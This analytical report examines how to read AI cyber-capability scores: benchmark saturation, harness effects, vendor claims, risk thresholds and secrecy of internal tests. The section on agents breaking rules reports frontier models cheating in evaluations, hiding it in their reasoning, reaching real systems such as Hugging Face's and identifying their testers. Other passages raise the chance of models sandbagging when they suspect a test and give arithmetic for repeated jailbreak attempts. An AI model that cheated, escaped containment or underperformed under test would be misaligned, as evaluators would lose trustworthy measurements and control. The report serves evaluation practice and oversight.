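False reports accumulate too, as they did in Heelan's runs. Suppose each run also produces two false reports, all different. One run then has a 30% chance of finding the flaw and produces 2 false reports, or about 7 per find. Five runs have an 83% chance of finding it and produce 10 false reports, or about 12 per find. The ratio worsens because later runs often find the same flaw again, while every false report is new work for the reviewers. It would worsen more slowly if the system repeated some false reports, since reviewers could discard the duplicates.

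If a system has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw in each independent run, it has an 83% chance of finding that flaw at least once in five runs. The same calculation doesn't work for an average of 30% across many flaws. A system that always finds the same 30 flaws out of 100 and never finds the other 70 will still have found only 30% of them after five runs.

The same uncertainty affects the choice between one long attempt and several short ones. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, so one long attempt uses as many tokens as 25 short ones. If every task had the same 5% chance of being solved in a short attempt, 25 independent attempts would solve 72% of the tasks (1 − 0.95²⁵), compared with 30% for the single long attempt. But if one task in twenty was easy and the others all needed more than 2 million tokens, the short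 attempts would still solve only 5%.

Evaluators can tell these cases apart by publishing the success rate for each task as well as the average. This requires repeated runs, which are wasteful on tasks that a model always or never solves. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests where the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable.

### Whole systems on CyberGym

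Extra tokens help only if the harness lets the agent use them. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI added a tool that condenses the agent's history for its 50-million-token runs. Without such a tool, a large-budget test could fail because the agent no longer had a record of its earlier work.

The harness's effect is hardest to separate from the model's when a vendor submits a whole system. Microsoft reports that its MDASH system's score on CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws, rose from 88.4% to 95.95% after Microsoft replaced 80% of the system's models with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. The new model uses only 5 billion of its 137 billion parameters at a time, which reduces the compute needed to run it.

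The rise might be smaller than it looks. MDASH scored 96% when any crash counted, but 90.4% when at least one of its inputs had to trigger the known flaw. Microsoft's model card does not specify which rule produced the 88.4%. If it was the stricter one, the like-for-like improvement is 2 percentage points instead of 7.5.

Even a fair comparison of the two scores would not show that the small model is better than the ones it replaced. Microsoft designed the model and MDASH together, so the model may have learned to do the specific tasks this harness uses it for. The company gives no CyberGym score for the model alone. It could separate the model's general ability from its fit with MDASH by running the old and new models in both MDASH and a plain harness. If the new model did better than the old ones in MDASH but worse in the plain harness, customers could expect the benefit only when using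 MDASH.

In *Ranked First on CyberGym*, the security vendor TrendAI claims a still higher score for its system AESIR, which it says produced working proofs of concept for 97% of the tasks, or about 1,460. TrendAI's copy of the August 2026 leaderboard lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. AESIR uses seven models from four developers, and its main model, Claude Opus 4.6, is older than both.

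About 30% of AESIR's proofs (roughly 440 of 1,460) used no language model, so they are no evidence of what any AI model can do. The system starts with fuzzing, which here means taking inputs that triggered related flaws, changing them slightly and feeding them to the program in large numbers. This saves defenders money because it solves the easier tasks in under two minutes, whereas an AI agent might take 18 minutes and $6. Fuzzing is expected to work well on CyberGym, since a fuzzer originally found every flaw in it.

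Whenever AESIR proves a flaw, it also stores the successful input and the strategy behind it for use on related tasks. The store holds more than 15,500 inputs from over 180 projects, and CyberGym covers 188 projects. TrendAI says AESIR never saw the patched programs while solving a task. However, it also reports spending about $6,000 on model fees over 60 rounds of development, which suggests that the 97% is a cumulative total from many rounds. Even if the system learned nothing between rounds, a task it had a 5% chance of solving in each round would have a 95% chance of being solved at least once in 60 independent rounds.

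The 97% therefore seems to measure how many flaws in a fixed set an expert team can reproduce with several models, conventional tools and long experience of that set. This is an engineering achievement, and it may predict performance on further flaws in the same projects, but it is weaker evidence of how the system would perform on a project it has never seen. TrendAI could test this by removing everything AESIR had stored about some of the projects and running it on them once.

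TrendAI concludes that a better model adds a few percentage points and a better system adds 50. Its comparison can't support these figures, because AESIR and the systems it was compared with differ in their models, stored knowledge and number of attempts as well as their engineering. A test of Opus 4.6 alone, with the same total budget, would be more informative.

### When an agent breaks the rules

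An agent can also raise its score by breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Every model AISI examined for this behaviour tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests without being prompted to. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

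The rates appear in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The Wilson interval for GPT-5.4 runs from about 11% to 18%, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks training methods matter more.

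These rates are minimum estimates, because AISI searched the records of each run with a language model, which may have missed some attempts. Asking the models is not a reliable alternative, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often left out the prohibited action. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

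AISI therefore has people review the records before it publishes a capability score. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected its published results. That assurance covers only the shortcuts its reviewers could recognise, and evaluators may not have time for such a review shortly before a release.

Scorers then have to decide how to score runs in which they catch the agent trying a prohibited shortcut. Suppose an agent recovers the flag in 50 of 100 runs and tries a shortcut in 12. Of those 12 runs, it gets the flag through the shortcut in 6, fails to cheat but then solves the task properly in 2, and never gets the flag in the other 4.

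| Rule for counting | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every flag | 50/100 | 50% |
| Count flags obtained by cheating as failures | 44/100 | 44% |
| Leave out runs won by cheating | 44/94 | 47% |
| Fail every run with an attempt to cheat | 42/100 | 42% |

For a capability score, the second rule is the safest default, because the agent demonstrated the intended skill in 44 runs. The third assumes that the agent would have done as well as usual in the runs it won by cheating, but it may have cheated because those tasks were too hard. The fourth discards two genuine solutions, which is justified only if the failed shortcut revealed something useful. Closing the shortcut and repeating the six affected runs is better still.

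The scorer should report the 12% separately, since a customer needs to know how often an agent ignores its limits. A shortcut can also demonstrate a dangerous skill. If an agent breaks into the evaluation software instead of solving the task, the scorer should record the break-in as well as the failure.

All of this depends on clear rules. In a test such as FrontierCyber, where the agent may use any route through the target, an unexpected attack counts as a success. AISI found that models often described a prohibited action as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the task. Faulty tasks may make this worse. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, the model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert.

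### Keeping agents away from real systems

In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted on real systems outside their tests, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such cases seem to be rare. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic found three in more than 141,000 runs. But developers do so many runs that even rare failures will occur.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it had made three promised changes and could resume most of its evaluation work:

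- AISI has tightened its controls on internet access. In its August report, AISI said that evaluators would now have to justify giving an agent access, which had previously been the default in its cyber ranges.
- It monitors evaluations as they run. The aim is to flag or block an action outside the task's scope, where earlier monitoring had detected the problem only afterwards.
- It has reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. The August plan included checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

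AISI's new approach assumes that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, so containment should not depend on the model's good behaviour.

Microsoft describes stricter isolation for its red team's benchmark tests of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. The test environment had no connection to the public internet, external services or the company's production systems, and everything the model produced stayed inside it. Microsoft controlled which tools the model could use, what code it could run and how data could move, and people reviewed the work.

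Isolation can change the score as well as the risk. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it and agents used it to download tools. Without access, an agent may fail because it lacks a common program, though evaluators can partly prevent this by installing likely tools beforehand. Isolation also stops the agent from raising its score by looking up a published solution. Scores from isolated tests are therefore not directly comparable with earlier scores from tests with internet access, even if the model and tasks are identical.

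Isolation also has to limit what an agent can learn about the people testing it. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of its research history. An agent with that information could probably tell it was being tested, and might behave differently as a result.

### Conditions to report

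Evaluators sometimes discover a fault in the test environment months after a run. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that they should keep a record of which version ran, which configuration applied, who approved it and what changed, so that a customer can find out whether the fault affected its results. For a reader to interpret a published score, the report should state:

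- the exact version of the model and the date of the test
- which safeguards were on, and how the evaluators counted refusals
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost per attempt, and whether the score was still rising when the agent reached them
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is an average or counts any success
- the harness, including its tools, all the models in it and anything it had stored from earlier attempts
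- whether engineers developed the harness on the same tasks, and for how many rounds
- what the agent could reach on the internet or any other network
- the rules the agent received, how many runs broke them and how the scorers treated those runs
- any runs or tasks that the evaluators excluded or repeated, with the reason
- any fault in the environment that they found later, and which results it affected

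## Judging what a score shows about capability and risk

A developer may use a score to decide whether to restrict a model, and a government may use it to decide whether to warn companies. Developers usually make such decisions by comparing the evidence with a threshold they set before testing.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two cyber thresholds that matter here, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

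- It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal.

A hardened system is one whose owner has closed unnecessary ways in and added strong defences. The wording does not specify how strong the defences must be or how many systems count as "many".

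OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. OpenAI immediately tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards exploiting known flaws in V8, is only indirect evidence for either condition. OpenAI also cites previously unknown flaws, which are more relevant. Two are in V8, and others come from expert-led tests of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to get from an ordinary account to root, the account with full control.

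These results show that Astra can do the kind of work the zero-day condition describes, but they cover few systems. OpenAI also doesn't say what its experts did during the tests, although the condition rules out human intervention. The Critical rating therefore depends partly on judgement. Accepting incomplete evidence is reasonable here because a mistaken High rating could release a dangerous tool to the public, which is worse than the delay and inconvenience to defenders that a mistaken Critical rating would cause.

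### Irregular's more cautious verdict

Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's benchmark of real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found zero-days in a widely used database, a browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but was unable to attack fully hardened targets successfully.

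The limits of those zero-days help explain the caution. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so Astra's exploit would not have taken over an ordinary browser by itself. The mobile zero-day let an app that already had permission to read text messages change or delete them, which is far less than control of the device. OpenAI reports a browser attack that did escape the sandbox. Neither company names the browser it used, so outsiders cannot tell whether the targets were equally hard to exploit.

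The two verdicts are compatible if Astra can break into many well-protected systems but not the best-protected ones, because OpenAI's threshold does not require success against every hardened target.

AISI's later test on Zero Energy, its simulated company network, is most relevant to OpenAI's condition about whole attacks. Given only the goal, GPT-6 Astra took over the research part of the network in all 11 completed runs. According to Help Net Security, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, and it is close to what OpenAI means by a new strategy. OpenAI's September announcement cited no comparable attack on a whole network.

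The test still does not prove that condition. Because of the router mistake, the agents skipped the company's outward-facing machines and did not carry out the whole attack. The result is also consistent with Irregular's verdict, since the network had some Windows protections off and no security team, and so was not fully hardened. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical too, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

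### How Google and Anthropic judge cyber risk

Google defines its critical level for cyber by harm rather than technique. A model reaches it by helping enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". To judge this, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. Experts estimated what each stage had cost the attackers and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

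The difference in wording could change a model's rating. A model that helped thousands of unskilled criminals carry out ordinary ransomware attacks might reach Google's critical level without finding any zero-days. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum described an emerging industry consensus on core cyber thresholds, but one company's rating still cannot be converted directly into another's.

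No benchmark measures expected harm, so Google DeepMind tests skills that would make attacks cheaper and has experts interpret the results. It also sets an alert threshold below the critical level as an early warning. Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold with a near-perfect result on the hard challenges, but Google DeepMind judged it still below the critical level because it completed none of the multi-stage attacks. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary, reports the same conclusion for the next version. Both results predate Gemini 4 Argon.

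Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company revise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. When deciding whether to release a model that has reached the critical level, Google also considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. The decision could therefore change even if the model's scores did not. For example, if a rival had already released an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google could judge that its own would add little risk.

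Anthropic's published results are harder to compare with a threshold. *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) describes tests ranging from single puzzles to simulated networks, and reports that Claude Opus 4 was better at changing its approach after a failure. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI quotes, places the model far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as exploit development but only modestly above Mythos Preview. These comparisons between models show progress, but not how capable a model must be before releasing it would require further protection.

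### AISI's time horizons

Thresholds are more useful if a developer can estimate when its models will reach them. AISI tracks progress with an 80% time horizon, measured in expert working time. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it would succeed on about 80% of similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It then fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024.

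Over a year, these rates lead to very different results:

- Doubling every 8 months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. A 16-minute horizon becomes 45 minutes.
- Doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9. A 16-minute horizon becomes 94 minutes.

Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the faster estimate does not depend on one unusual model. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software tasks run by METR, a research non-profit.

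Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both cyber trends. AISI could not measure the margin precisely because Mythos Preview never failed any of the six longest tasks (8 to 12 hours). Repeated runs of the same six tasks reveal little about how it would perform on others of that length. If the six are a random sample of such tasks, the Wilson interval for Mythos Preview's success rate runs from 61% to 100%. At 61%, its horizon would be shorter than eight hours, while at nearly 100% it could be much longer than 12. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. More long tasks would help, but timing human experts on each one takes many hours.

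### Epoch's cyber index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into an index. The leading models' scores on it had risen in roughly a straight line since early 2025. A model is seven months ahead of trend if the line reaches its score seven months after the model appeared.

By this measure, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both were probably ahead of trend, but the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

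Some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because evaluators tested two different versions. An early checkpoint was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave to selected companies in April was much stronger. Readers comparing results for "Mythos Preview" need to know which version was tested.

The index mainly measures how well models build exploits, because Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still distinguished between the best models. To assess that skill, Epoch AI looked instead at CVEs from 21 organisations. The number of high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, as companies used Mythos Preview to search their own code.

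The flaws companies found with Mythos Preview might show that the model was better at finding them, or only that the companies were searching harder, since Anthropic had offered them up to $100 million in free use of it. In curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. A recall test that gave Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget could separate the two explanations.

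### Kimi K3 and the open-weight lag

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot planned to release it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. CAISI (2026) published the counts below, and the Wilson intervals are calculated from them.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws used to run code | 0 of 41 (0–9%) | 20 of 41 on average (34–64%) |
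| The Last Ones, average steps | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, completed attempts | 1 of 10 (2–40%) | 6 of 10 (31–83%) and 7 of 10 (40–89%) |

The gap in running code is too large to be due to chance. The completion rates are weaker evidence because their intervals overlap, but the average number of steps differs in the same direction. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench overall, all of it for partial progress. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, scored 24%.

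CAISI also places models on a combined scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 50% chance would have about a 91% chance after that gain. CAISI calls the whole assessment preliminary, and Kimi K3's position on the scale is especially uncertain because it depends on ExploitBench alone.

Kimi K3 and the closed models may differ less in risk than in capability. The evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards for the test, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

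AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag by matching an open-weight model to an earlier closed model with similar results and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks and like Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in the cyber ranges. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

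The 4-to-7-month range reflects differences between tests and models, so it is not a confidence interval. The short-task comparison used 70 tasks, so a model that solved 60% of them would have a 95% Wilson interval of about 48% to 71%. Two models with equal scores could therefore differ noticeably in ability. AISI regards the cyber ranges as even weaker evidence because it has only a few.

The estimate also describes how long open models took to catch up with older closed models, not how long they will take to match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the lag held, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that British officials similarly expect that comparable open-weight models may appear in 2027.

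A cheaper model could partly make up for lower ability by allowing more attempts. A full-length run in one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of success, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in The Last Ones than an older Claude model that was itself behind the best.

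### Why 97% may be no better than 95%

On a nearly saturated benchmark such as CyberGym, faulty tasks can determine which model appears to be ahead. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's 1,507 task descriptions are too vague. That is about 75 tasks, which leaves about 1,432 sound ones. The table shows three hypothetical systems.

| System | Sound tasks solved | Faulty tasks credited | Score |
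|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,432 | 0 | 95.0% |
| B | 1,432 | 30 | 97.0% |
| C | 1,402 | 60 | 97.0% |

Systems A and B are equally good at every task that tests the intended skill. B scores higher because it guessed correctly on some vague tasks, perhaps by submitting inputs for many different flaws. C also scores higher than A, even though it failed 30 sound tasks that A solved.

A significance test would not reveal whether faulty tasks caused a gap between two systems' scores. With 1,507 tasks, a gap of two percentage points is about 2.8 standard errors, which most researchers would call significant. The test can show that the systems behave differently on these tasks, but not that the difference reflects skill. Evaluators need to remove or repair the faulty tasks and then compare the scores again.

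A benchmark's maximum achievable score can also be far below 100%. The ExploitGym researchers told Epoch AI that, with protections off, an agent could probably gain control through only 60–70% of the software flaws in the benchmark. If that share is 65%, GPT-6 Astra's score of 42.4% is about two-thirds of the maximum.

Irregular's results show how saturation can hide progress. On its short network-attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and Astra averaged 100%, so the gain could not have been larger than 6 points. On FrontierCyber, where there was far more room to improve, the success rate rose from 15% for Sol to 38% for Astra.

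### From a test to a real attack

A high score may overstate the danger mainly because the tests lack defenders. Irregular's short tasks include tests of evasion, on which Astra averaged 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Astra's large gains elsewhere may therefore not have made it harder to detect. This evidence is limited because the set has only 22 tasks and evasion is one of three subjects.

The Last Ones has only about 20 machines, and small networks are also easier to search. Mathur quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would first have to get into the network and avoid or outpace its defenders.

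An attacker using a released model must get past its safeguards too. OpenAI reports that in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. This calculation only shows why a high refusal rate is not complete protection, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring.

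Other features of the tests make models look less dangerous than they are. AISI used up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its ranges and found that performance would probably keep improving with more. A criminal group could use more tokens, or have an expert watch for when the agent gets stuck. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm with early access to Mythos Preview, claimed that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. This was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests how much models might add to a skilled team's work.

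According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models could do in the simulated network, but a good security team could push their success rate against real companies below that floor.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model deliberately did badly when it suspected a test, its score would understate the danger, and a larger budget would not correct the error.

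Attackers can also try many targets. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking into any given company would have a 99% chance of getting into at least one of 500, if the attempts were independent. At the $168 median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in Zero Energy, the 500 attempts would cost $84,000. A success rate low enough to reassure one company may therefore still alarm a government responsible for all of them.

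The simulated network has no defenders, so a company with staff watching for intruders day and night has good reason to think the tests overstate its risk. A company where nobody reads the alarms until morning is much closer to the test conditions. Engadget reports that the NCSC advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

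## Deciding what to publish and what to keep internal

Evaluators who publish a score must also decide how much of the test to release. The CyberGym team published its benchmark, so other people can rerun the tasks and look for mistakes. When Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber in September 2026, it quoted results from three internal tests and released none of the tasks. Evaluators have some good reasons to keep tests private, but those reasons rarely justify everything they withhold.

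### Reasons for secrecy

| Reason | Stated or inferred | What it can justify withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Published tasks enter training data | Stated | Tasks and answers |
| Attackers could use unpatched flaws or working exploits | Stated | Details of a flaw until users have the patch, and exploits for longer |
| Agents could look up or steal the answers | Stated | Answers and grading software |
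| The code belongs to the company or its customers | Inferred | Code and customers' names |
| The test has commercial value | Inferred | Tasks, while the evaluator can still sell them |

Evaluators most often give contamination as their reason for keeping tasks internal. Popa and Flynn cite avoiding it as the advantage of testing on undisclosed Chrome flaws, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cite it for holding back 150 of CWE-bench's 250 tasks. It is a stronger reason to withhold planted flaws than real ones, because real ones become public once the maintainer fixes them.

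Model developers can still see tasks that are kept off the internet. During a CWE-bench run, the agent can connect only to the model's API, through which the developer receives whatever code the model reads and the model's attempted repair. A contract can forbid the developer to train on this material, but outsiders can't check whether it complies.

Keeping a benchmark private does not prevent models from saturating it. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Contamination might explain part of that, but Gemini 3 Pro also solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google DeepMind's unpublished set.

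The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold details temporarily. OpenAI is withholding the names of the software in its Sandbox Bench while it reports the flaws. Irregular is using responsible disclosure for flaws found in its tests, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and allows time for a fix. Once users have installed the patch, there is little reason to hide the flaw. A working exploit can stay dangerous for much longer, because many machines keep running the old version.

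Agents could realistically steal answers. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that agents can retrieve published fixes or exploit weaknesses in the grading software, and agents under test have already broken into real systems, including Hugging Face's. Keeping an answer unpublished does not protect it if an agent can reach the machine that stores it, so CWE-bench also isolates its agents. Its checks reject the published patch for the original flaw.

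Companies probably keep some of their tests secret because of who owns the systems being tested, though the companies discussed here do not say so. Wiz, the cloud security company behind one of Google's figures, could hardly publish a benchmark that exposed weaknesses in its customers' systems. Google does not say whether Wiz's benchmark contains any such weaknesses. This reason for secrecy is much weaker for Chrome, because most of its code is open source and the patches eventually become public. Google could list the flaws in its Chrome tests once it has fixed them.

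Commercial value as a reason for keeping tasks internal is also an inference. Irregular spent six months building the first version of FrontierCyber, and a competitor could copy a published version in an afternoon. This is an ordinary business reason and gives readers no grounds for trusting the score. It does not always prevent publication, since Collinear AI sells evaluations and still released 100 of CWE-bench's tasks.

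None of these five reasons normally prevents an evaluator from publishing the number of flaws, the number of false reports, the names of the models or the number of attempts allowed. The one exception is the number of unpatched flaws in a named product. Attackers could infer from it that the product is worth searching, so an evaluator might delay publishing it until the maintainer has fixed the flaws.

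### What secrecy costs

The most obvious drawback of keeping tasks private is that outsiders can't repeat the test. Google DeepMind's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 68% on CWE-bench, while the benchmark's own team reports 64.2%. Anyone who wants to explain the gap can start by running the 100 public tasks. If two companies disagreed about a score on Wiz's benchmark, outsiders couldn't do the same because its tasks aren't public.

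Secrecy also makes it easier to publish only the flattering results. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good rival on ten internal tests, and each test has a 5% chance of giving the company's model a large lead by luck. The chance of at least one such lead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the company publishes only that test, readers see a large lead and don't learn about the other nine tests. With a well-known public benchmark, readers can at least notice that a score is missing. There is no evidence that Google selected its results this way, but readers can't rule it out from the announcement.

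Defects are also harder to find in private tests. Microsoft and depthfirst could trace many failures on CyberGym to vague descriptions or mismatched formats because they had the tasks. Collinear AI has released the records of 4,400 attempts, four by each of eleven agents on each public task, so outsiders can look for correct patches that the grader rejected. When a test is private, readers depend on the evaluator to look for its own mistakes and admit them. AISI did this when it reported the router mistake in Zero Energy, which made its result less impressive. A company that quotes one line from an internal test in a product launch has less reason to disclose such mistakes.

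### Google's claim about Wiz's benchmark

Google says that Wiz found "+7.5-9.7% higher recall" for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber on its internal penetration-testing benchmark, at a cost 2.3 to 5.2 times lower than "other leading frontier models". Google gives no further details of the test, so readers don't know:

- how many flaws the benchmark contains
- the recall of either Google's model or its rivals
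- how many false reports each model produced
- which rivals Wiz tested, and how many
- the harness, budget, number of attempts and safeguards for each model.

Without a baseline, even the size of the gain is unclear. It could be in percentage points, which are added to the rivals' recall, or relative, which would multiply their recall by 1.075 to 1.097.

| Rivals' recall | Google's recall if the gain is in points | Google's recall if the gain is relative |
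|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37.5–39.7% | 32.3–32.9% |
| 60% | 67.5–69.7% | 64.5–65.8% |
| 90% | 97.5–99.7% | 96.8–98.7% |

The table uses one baseline per row for simplicity. If the range covers two or more rivals, each had its own.

Google's other writing is not consistent enough to show whether a plain "%" means a relative gain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the model card for the general-purpose version, uses "pp" for percentage points in its safety results, which might suggest that "%" means a relative gain, but a footnote to the same results refers to a "percentage increase".

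The number of flaws determines whether the gain could be luck. Suppose each model makes one pass through a list of n flaws, the rival finds a share p₁, and Google's model finds a share p₂. If the two results are independent, the gap reaches the usual standard of significance when n is at least

(1.96/(p₂ − p₁))² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]

From a baseline of 60%, a test needs about 310 flaws to distinguish a gain of 7.5 points from chance. A relative gain of 7.5% is only 4.5 points and requires about 890 flaws. Wiz could use fewer by comparing the models' results on each flaw, since the models presumably searched the same systems. But on a list of 40 flaws, a gain of 7.5 points would mean finding only three more flaws.

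The number of false reports could change how useful the result is to a customer. Most security teams would not want slightly higher recall if it came with ten times as many false reports.

Refusals could produce the whole gap. A model that can find 68% of the flaws but refuses one task in eight would score 59.5% if refusals count as failures. Two equally skilled models could therefore score 8.5 points apart, which is within Google's range. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber has looser cyber safeguards than the general-purpose version, and Google does not say whether the rival models in Wiz's comparison had their safeguards on. A customer who can only buy the restricted rival might reasonably count its refusals as failures, but the gap would not show that Google's model was better at finding flaws.

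The claimed cost advantage may also be temporary. Android Authority, a technology news site, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash has an introductory price that will later double. Google's announcement gives no separate price for the Cyber version. If Wiz based its calculation on the introductory price and the Cyber version's price doubles too, the advantage will shrink to about 1.2 to 2.6 times.

#### Google owns Wiz

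Google completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz on 11 March 2026, almost six months before it published the claim. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that advised Google on the deal, announced in *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026) that Wiz would join Google Cloud. Wiz kept its brand, according to SecurityWeek's *Wiz Joins Google Cloud as Landmark Acquisition Closes* (2026).

The figure should count as a developer's own result because Google owns Wiz. Wiz's separate brand makes it easy to mistake the figure for an outside assessment. Google lists it among examples of how it secures its own code but does not mention the ownership. The website i-SCOOP repeated the figure and attributed it to "Security firm Wiz".

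Google's ownership of Wiz does not make the figure false. Wiz's engineers know penetration testing well, and a poor tool would waste their time and lose them customers. But an independent tester could have published a result that embarrassed Google, and nobody outside Google knows whether Wiz could have. Popa and Flynn report that Wiz's staff had also given Google early feedback on the previous model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. If Google used that feedback in training, the new model may have improved most on the kinds of system that Wiz tests.

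### The 20-language test and the Chrome patches

In Google's second internal test, a model must find flaws in complex codebases across 20 programming languages. Google reports a success rate above 70%. Android Authority reports 71%, compared with 58.9% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 46.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

This is more informative than the Wiz claim because it includes a baseline and names two models. It is good evidence of progress at Google if all three models had the same set-up and the test has at least a few hundred flaws. With only 100 flaws and one attempt at each, the 12.1-point gap between 3.8 Flash Cyber and 3.7 Flash would be about 1.8 standard errors, just short of statistical significance. The figures do not show how Google compares with its competitors. The 71% is hard to interpret by itself because Google doesn't define a success, count false reports or say how many flaws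 come from each language. The mix of languages matters because models found a far larger share of the JavaScript flaws than of the C flaws in HoF-Bench.

The third test compared patches for flaws in Chrome. Google says 3.8 Flash Cyber produced "2.6 times more correct patches" than the strongest commercial rivals, which are much larger models. Google probably means 2.6 times as many, although the phrase literally means 3.6 times as many. It gives no counts, so the result could be 13 patches against 5 or 260 against 100. Google also doesn't name the rivals or say who judged the patches, which matters because automatic checks can accept many bad ones.

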